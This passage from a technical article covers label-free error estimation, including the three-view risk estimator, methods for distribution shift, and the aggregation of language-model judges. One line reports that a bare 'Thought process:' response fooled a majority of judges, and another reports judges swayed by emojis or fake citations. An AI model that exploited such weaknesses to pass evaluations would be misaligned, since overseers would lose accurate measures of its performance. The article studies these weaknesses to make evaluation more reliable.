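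The estimator relies on the views to distinguish the classes, and a failing model may be losing that distinction. This qualifies the survey's claim that risk estimation may work even where prediction is hopeless.

The three classifiers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the two classes are equally common. If a shift reduces the second and third classifiers to random guessing but leaves the first at 0.9, all three average products become zero. They would also be zero if the first classifier were guessing too. The answers have the same distribution in both cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them, even though a majority vote is right 70% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

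An analyst could still raise the alarm from such data without a precise estimate. If all three products are zero, at least two of the classifiers must be guessing, so a majority vote can be right at most 75% of the time, even if the third is perfect. But applying the formula mechanically to a finite sample is dangerous. With 10,000 inputs and three guessing classifiers, each product has a standard error of 0.01. Products of 0.015, 0.012 and 0.001 would not be unusual, and the square-root formula would then estimate the first classifier's accuracy at 71%.

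A model can also give the same answer to every input. If all three classifiers answer "no tumor" for every scan from the second hospital, their error rate is the share of scans that show tumors. That share could be 1% or 60%, and it can't be determined from the identical answers. When the views are this uninformative, $\lambda$ is zero, and so is the smallest singular value of the pairwise table $P_{12}$, which an analyst can compute without labels. A sensible safety check would treat a value near zero as a failure instead of reporting a risk.

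Even an exact risk has limited value for safety, because it is an average. Suppose that on one scan in 10,000 a model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of only 1 in 20,000. The log loss on that scan is about 10, which adds 0.001 to the average, far too little to notice in an estimate from 10,000 scans. The log loss also doesn't distinguish between a missed tumor and a false alarm. Liang told Kumar that average accuracy is "not a good interface for AI safety" and wondered what anyone should do with a system that is 80% reliable. He preferred systems that can decline to answer. Another paper from the same grant describes a program that translates questions into formal queries and, if its modeling assumptions hold, either translates correctly or abstains.

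### What rival methods assume

Most other methods for estimating error without labels rely on the old labeled data and an assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that such a method can work for any classifier only if its assumption is strong enough to determine the probability of each label given each input on the new distribution. In that sense, finding a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Steinhardt and Liang can assume less because they estimate the risk of one given model and need independence only for that model's scores.

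Garg and colleagues also show that two common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, can give different error estimates from the same data. Under label shift, the share of each class changes but the inputs within each class stay the same. Suppose that 10% of the first hospital's scans show tumors, and that a dark spot appears on 90% of those scans and on 10% of the rest. A classifier that flags every spot is wrong 10% of the time. At the second hospital, half of the unlabeled scans have a spot, which is consistent with either assumption. Under covariate shift, a spot still means a tumor half the time, and the error rate is about 26%. Under label shift, half of the second hospital's scans must show tumors, and the error rate is still 10%.

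Importance weighting is the standard estimator under covariate shift. It multiplies the loss on each old labeled example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, the ratio of the input's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old. It requires overlap, meaning that the inputs found in the new data must also occur in the old data. One reviewer wondered whether the digit experiment was just a case of covariate shift. Dimming doesn't change which digit an image shows, but the training set contains hardly any images that look like the heavily dimmed ones, so importance weighting would have few relevant examples to reweight.

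Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of choosing the wrong assumption in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will not renew. In one scenario, the service has more customers who listen little. In another, a database fault records zero activity for a random half of the customers, whose behavior hasn't changed. Recorded activity falls in both. Leest and colleagues compared importance weighting with a method based on optimal transport, which matches new records to old labeled ones and assumes that only the recorded features have changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

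| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its own assumption was true. When both changes occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming performance had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the data pipeline itself, since one can't tell from the shift in the recorded features what caused it.

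Other methods use the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old validation inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. They then estimate the new accuracy as the share of new inputs above the same threshold. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on the old data and 90% of its answers there have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of its answers on the new data are above that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It depends on the threshold remaining appropriate after the shift, and they point out that it must fail on some shifts.

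Medical imaging is one current application. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a confidence-based tool that reduced the error of accuracy estimates by 36.4% relative to existing methods. It is intended for changes in how scanners acquire images, and users have to make sure that the old and new data follow the same labeling concept. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that when the relation between inputs and labels changes, a model can remain confident in predictions that have become wrong.

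Confidence can also mislead when a model confidently assigns nearly everything to a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 label-free measures and found that the best ones also account for how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Their most robust measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of the model's predicted probabilities for every input. With two classes, the scaled score is 1 for a model that is always certain and chooses each class half the time. It falls to 0.71 if the model is certain but always chooses the same class, and to 0.5 if it always gives both classes 50%. The measure remained reliable under moderate class imbalance. Severe imbalance is harder because even a perfect model would choose one class almost every time.

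Steinhardt later helped develop a method that predicts error without using confidence or independent views. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) label the new inputs with the model's own predictions and fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on them. They fine-tune a second copy on the same number of original training examples, then measure the distance between the two copies' parameters. If the new inputs have little in common with the training data, the model's predictions on them preserve little of what it learned, so the distance is large.

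On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this distance explained 97.2% of the variation in true error, against 93.9% for Garg and colleagues' method. All the methods did well while the error was below 40%. Above that, confidence-based estimates were often too low, but the projection norm remained accurate even at errors of 90%, a range where the three-view estimator may have little information to use. However, the projection norm needs about 1,000 inputs or more, and on language tasks it explained only about 60% of the variation. Analysts also need some shifted data with known error rates to convert the distance into an error estimate. Swapping the meanings of two labels changes neither the distance nor the optimistic risk.

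*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) proves a limit on what more unlabeled data can fix. It studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. The set should contain the true label with, say, 90% probability for every class separately, because a good overall average can hide repeated failures on a rare class. This requires a suitable score threshold for each class. The paper constructs two distributions with the same labeled source data and the same unlabeled target inputs but different correct thresholds. Any label-free rule that is safe for both must return unnecessarily large sets for one of them, however many inputs it uses.

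The result applies to unrestricted shift. It does not rule out guarantees under assumptions that narrow down the possible distributions, such as covariate shift, label shift or the three-view assumption. Without such an assumption, the remedy is to label some of the new data. For ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 57 labeled examples per class to set a finite threshold for each. Estimating an overall error rate takes fewer labels, since 400 randomly chosen inputs give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points under any shift. But some labels arrive too late to help. Leest and colleagues note that a lender may learn of a default only months after approving the loan.

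## Language-model judges and the failure of independence

Four of the six reviewers of Steinhardt and Liang's 2016 paper questioned the three-view assumption. One compared it to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats an input's features as independent given the label, and wrote that this "almost never holds". The same reviewer asked whether the assumption could be tested, and how wrong the estimates would be if it failed. Another disagreed that the assumption was "surprisingly weak". For example, if the features follow normal curves within each class, the assumption rules out any correlation between features in different views.

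The assumption is weaker than that of naive Bayes, because it allows any dependence within a view. But views often share more than the label. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of the digit 4, which people write in several ways. If one part of an image looks like a 4 with an open top, other parts probably will too, so the parts are not independent even among fours.

Their answer is that the views only need to be independent given a finer hidden variable $z$, whose value determines the label. Here $z$ could have 11 values: one for each of the other nine digits and two for the two styles of 4. Let $z$ have $k'$ values, let $q_j$ be the share of inputs with value $j$, and let $r(j)$ be the label that goes with that value. View $v$ then gives the true label an average score of

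$$\sum_j q_j\,(M'_v)_{r(j),\,j},$$

where $M'_v$ has a column of average scores for each value of $z$. As before, subtracting the three views' averages from the average of $A$ gives the risk. The method requires every $M'_v$ to have rank $k'$. Ten class scores give a matrix with ten rows, which cannot have rank 11, so the analyst has to add an eleventh score to each view that helps to separate open fours from closed ones. That takes some idea of what the subclasses are and how many there are. The analyst must also assign 11 recovered columns to ten digits without seeing any labels.

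Steinhardt and Liang did not show how to handle dependence that such a variable doesn't explain. In their preprint, they call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of the framework. They leave open whether risk estimation is possible when the views are somewhat dependent, and how many more views it would require.

### How shared errors distort the estimate

A small change to the three classifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 shows how much damage dependence can do. If their errors are independent, the first two are both wrong on 2% of inputs. Suppose that they are both wrong on 5% instead, perhaps because their developers used the same mislabeled scans for training. Their individual accuracies stay the same, and the third classifier still errs independently of them. The first two now give the same answer on 80% of inputs instead of 74%, so their average product rises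 from 0.48 to 0.60. The square-root formula then gives

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.32}{0.24}} \approx 0.894,$$

an accuracy of 0.947. The other estimates change too:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.800 | 0.835 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.700 | 0.679 |
| Majority vote | 0.890 | 0.927 |

The formula treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. It cuts the first classifier's estimated error rate almost in half and underestimates the accuracy of the third, the only one that shares no errors. More data would not correct these estimates. The analyst could not detect the problem from the data, because three accuracies can nearly always match three products exactly.

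A fourth classifier provides a warning. If it is 75% accurate and errs independently of the others, the three quantities that should be equal are

$$m_{12}m_{34} = 0.120, \qquad m_{13}m_{24} = 0.096, \qquad m_{14}m_{23} = 0.096,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the average product for classifiers $i$ and $j$. The mismatch shows that some errors are not independent, but not whose. The same data would arise if classifiers 3 and 4 shared errors, 1 and 2 did not, and the accuracies were 0.947, 0.835, 0.679 and 0.724.

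The check can miss an error source that affects all four classifiers. Suppose they all detect a dark spot on the scan instead of the tumor itself, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 and independent errors about the spot. All three quantities are then equal, and the formula gives exactly those accuracies. But if the spot matches the diagnosis on only 80% of scans, the first classifier's true accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$.

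### Language models as judges

Developers now often use large language models, called judges, to grade the output of other language models, because grading by human experts is slow and expensive. A panel of judges poses the same problem as a set of classifiers without labels. Each judge votes on whether an answer is correct, and the analyst wants to know how often the graded model succeeds. But the judges may have learned from much of the same text, and they often have similar designs and receive the same instructions.

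It isn't hard to make language-model judges fail together. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of judges the correct answer to each question and a response containing only the words "Thought process:". A majority of the judges accepted this response as correct 67% of the time.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study judges of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. They give formulas for three judges that work even if the judges' error rates differ between successes and failures. Each judge votes 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $\pi$ be the true share of successes, and let $a_j$ be the share of successes that judge $j$ passes minus the share of failures it passes. Subtract each judge's average vote from its votes, and let $c_{jk}$ and $c_{123}$ be the average products of the results for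 two and three judges. If the judges are independent given the true outcome, then

$$c_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)\,a_j a_k, \qquad c_{123} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,a_1a_2a_3.$$

The $a$'s cancel in the ratio $r = c_{123}^2/(c_{12}c_{13}c_{23})$, and rearranging gives $\pi(1-\pi) = 1/(r+4)$. Suppose $c_{12} = 0.063$, $c_{13} = 0.0504$, $c_{23} = 0.042$ and $c_{123} = -0.01008$. Then $r$ is 0.762 and $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.21, so the success rate is either 30% or 70%. If every judge is more likely to pass a success than a failure, the success rate must be 70%, because $c_{123}$ is negative. The $a$'s can then be calculated from the $c_{jk}$.

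Real judges don't seem to be independent in this way. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs labeled by experts. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. Run length alone can therefore make judges err together. If half the successes were short runs and half were long, two of the judges would both miss 27% of successes, compared with 18% if their errors were independent.

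Applying the formulas separately to runs of similar length would remove that problem. But even among runs with the same outcome and similar length, dependence between judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.70, where zero would mean independence. Two of the judges used the same underlying model.

As Ameur and colleagues raised the dependence between judges to 0.231 in simulations, the average error of the label-free estimate of the success rate grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Real panels may do worse, if the two measures of dependence are comparable. An analyst can report a range instead of a single number by assuming a limit on how far the moments depart from the formulas. In one simulated case the true success rate was 52.5%, the formulas gave 50.2%, and the range that allowed for the full dependence was 41.3% to 59.7%. An analyst can't work out the limit from the three judges' votes and needs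 another source, such as a set of human labels.

### Modeling the dependence

With more than three judges, an analyst can try to learn from the votes which judges depend on each other. Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, did this for hand-written labeling rules, using the inverse of the covariance matrix of the rules' answers. If the covariance matrix included the true label, its inverse would have a zero entry for any two rules that don't help predict each other once all the other variables are known. Leaving out the unknown label adds a simple pattern across the whole inverse. If only a few pairs of rules are directly linked, an algorithm can separate this pattern from the few large entries that mark the links. Using the links raised F1 scores by up to 4.64 points compared with assuming independence.

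CARE applies the same separation to language-model judges, but allows for hidden properties besides quality that affect many judges at once. Zhao and colleagues call these confounders, and an example is the length of an answer. One version of CARE works in three steps:

1. Estimate the direct links between judges from the inverse covariance matrix.
2. Divide the judges into three groups with no strong links between groups.
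3. Treat the groups as three views and apply tensor decomposition, with four hidden states: good or bad quality, each with or without the confounder.

This resembles Steinhardt and Liang's finer hidden variable, since each of the four states determines the quality. The method needs many judges because a single yes-or-no judge has only two possible scores, too few to meet the rank condition for four states.

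Zhao and colleagues tested this version on six tasks, using panels of small models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method's verdict matched the human verdict.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot reply | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comment | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
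| Safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Preferred summary | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

On the "better" and "safer" tasks, Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independence, did 15 points worse than a simple majority vote, as one would expect if it gave extra weight to judges that made the same mistakes. CARE beat both on every task, although an older method, MACE, did slightly better than CARE on "safer", at 73.5%.

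A second version of CARE, for numerical scores, had the lowest error on all six datasets where Zhao and colleagues tested it. On one of these datasets, its error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting, which is their headline figure, and 9% lower than that of averaging the judges' scores. All these tests measure how well CARE grades individual answers, not how accurately it estimates a model's overall success rate.

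The guarantee for the tensor version assumes that three independent groups exist and that the algorithm finds them. In a simulation with 12 judges, random groups gave more than ten times the error of groups based on the estimated links. Zhao and colleagues also chose CARE's settings by its performance on a labeled validation set of 15% of the data.

Another approach is to put the dependence into the probability model itself. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets. With votes $s_j$ of 0 or 1, the probability of a set of votes given the true label $y$ is proportional to

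$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} s_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} s_j s_k\Big).$$

The number $h_j$ sets judge $j$'s own tendency to vote 1, and a positive $W_{jk}$ makes judges $j$ and $k$ more likely to vote 1 together. If every $W_{jk}$ is zero, the judges are independent given the label.

The paper proves that ignoring the $W$'s can cause errors that adding more judges cannot fix. Suppose that half of all answers are unsafe. On safe answers, 40% of the judges vote "unsafe". On 80% of the unsafe answers, 95% of the judges vote "unsafe", and on the other 20%, only 5% do. Each judge is better than chance, but a method that assumes independence will classify that 20% as safe, which makes it wrong on 10% of all answers no matter how many judges there are. A method that models the dependence can learn that near-unanimity in either direction means the answer is unsafe.

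Balasubramanian and colleagues tested six language models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks. Their method was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answers a question, 79% on toxic comments and 68% on whether a summary is accurate. A weighted vote that assumes independence scored 82%, 72% and 61%. A simpler version of their method, in which the $W$'s are the same for both labels, scored between the two.

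This flexibility requires more judges. With three judges, the full model has 13 unknowns, but the vote frequencies provide only seven independent numbers. With six, it has 43 unknowns and the frequencies provide 63 independent numbers, so a unique solution is possible but not guaranteed. The model also leaves out any dependence among three or more judges beyond what the pairs imply. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove how well the best rule performs when the model's parameters are known, but they don't prove that their fitting procedure finds those parameters. They suggest checking the result on a small labeled set.

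### When the hidden variable is not correctness

All these methods infer a hidden variable from the pattern of votes and then call it quality or correctness. Steinhardt warns in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a post on value learning, that naming a hidden variable after something doesn't mean the variable represents it. He imagines a model that infers people's preferences from the drinks they buy, but has no data on the weather. People buy more cold drinks on warm days, so the model may attribute the effect of temperature to another factor that varies with it. The model can then predict purchases very well and still be wrong about preferences. Unlike overfitting, this error doesn't go away with more data.

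The hidden variable that best explains a panel's agreement might be the length of the answer. CARE can separate length from quality in some cases. Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length, to a panel of ten language models and two human raters. CARE found one factor that most of the stronger models and both humans shared, and another that mainly reflected the length program and one small language model.

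CARE must still decide which factor is quality. By default, it picks the one that accounts for most of the shared variation between judges. This choice gave the lowest error on all four scoring datasets where CARE found more than one factor, but it fails if the judges respond more to length than to quality. In a simulation where eight of every 12 scores depended only on the confounder, the accuracy of the version of CARE that uses pairwise covariances fell toward chance as the confounder grew stronger. The tensor version remained accurate, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct groups and some labels to identify which hidden states meant good quality.

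Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred variable by how well it predicts what happens in many different situations, including ones that the data don't cover. One such test for judges is to change an answer's style but not its content. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had added emojis or a fake citation to answers. Judges scored the original and altered answers from 1 to 10. The emojis changed CARE's combined score by 0.38 points on average and the average of the judges' scores by 0.51. The fake citation changed them by 0.23 and 0.33. This kind of test can expose a score that depends on style, but a score that was the same for every answer would also pass.

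### Auditing a random sample

Human labels for a random sample of outputs avoid the problem, because they measure correctness directly. Ameur and colleagues combine them with the judges' votes using the estimator

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat y_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\Big].$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted chance that run $i$ succeeded, based on the judges' votes. $R_i$ is 1 if a human checks the run and 0 otherwise, $\varphi_i$ is the probability of that check, and $y_i$ is the human's verdict. For example, suppose the predictions for 1,000 runs average 60%. Humans check a random 100 of them and find a success rate 8 points below the average prediction for those 100. The estimate is then 52%.

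Because humans check a random sample of runs, the estimate is unbiased even if all the judges make the same mistakes, provided that each run's prediction is made without using that run's label. The judges still make the estimate more precise. If their combined verdict matches the human label on 90% of runs, the standard error in this example is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the 100 labels alone.

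In the simulation where the label-free error rose to 3.4 points, auditing 10% of runs kept the error between 0.6 and 1.0 points at every level of dependence. The label-free estimate was about as good when the dependence was weakest, with an error of 0.9 points. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit whenever there is money for one, with the panel's label-free estimate as a supplementary analysis. Most of their evidence comes from simulations, and they have not yet tested the procedure on real agents with live judges.

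A judge's error rates, estimated from one agent's labeled runs, may not hold for another agent. For example, the judge may be much harsher on an agent whose runs are longer. Evaluators nevertheless often measure the error rates once and use them to correct every agent's scores. In a simulation with four agents, this method was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Randomly auditing the agents' own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points.

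When labels are very scarce, limits on the judge's error rates can make the estimate more stable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate by maximum likelihood from a small set of human labels and a much larger set of labels from a single judge. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 known failures, for instance, the estimate of the share it flags would be restricted to between about 67% and 87%. The true rate may fall outside the range, so the method accepts some bias to reduce variance. A version that does this separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when there were few labels. Because the method uses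 only one judge, it doesn't need to assume that judges err independently, but the human-labeled outputs must be a random sample from the same model that the judge is grading.
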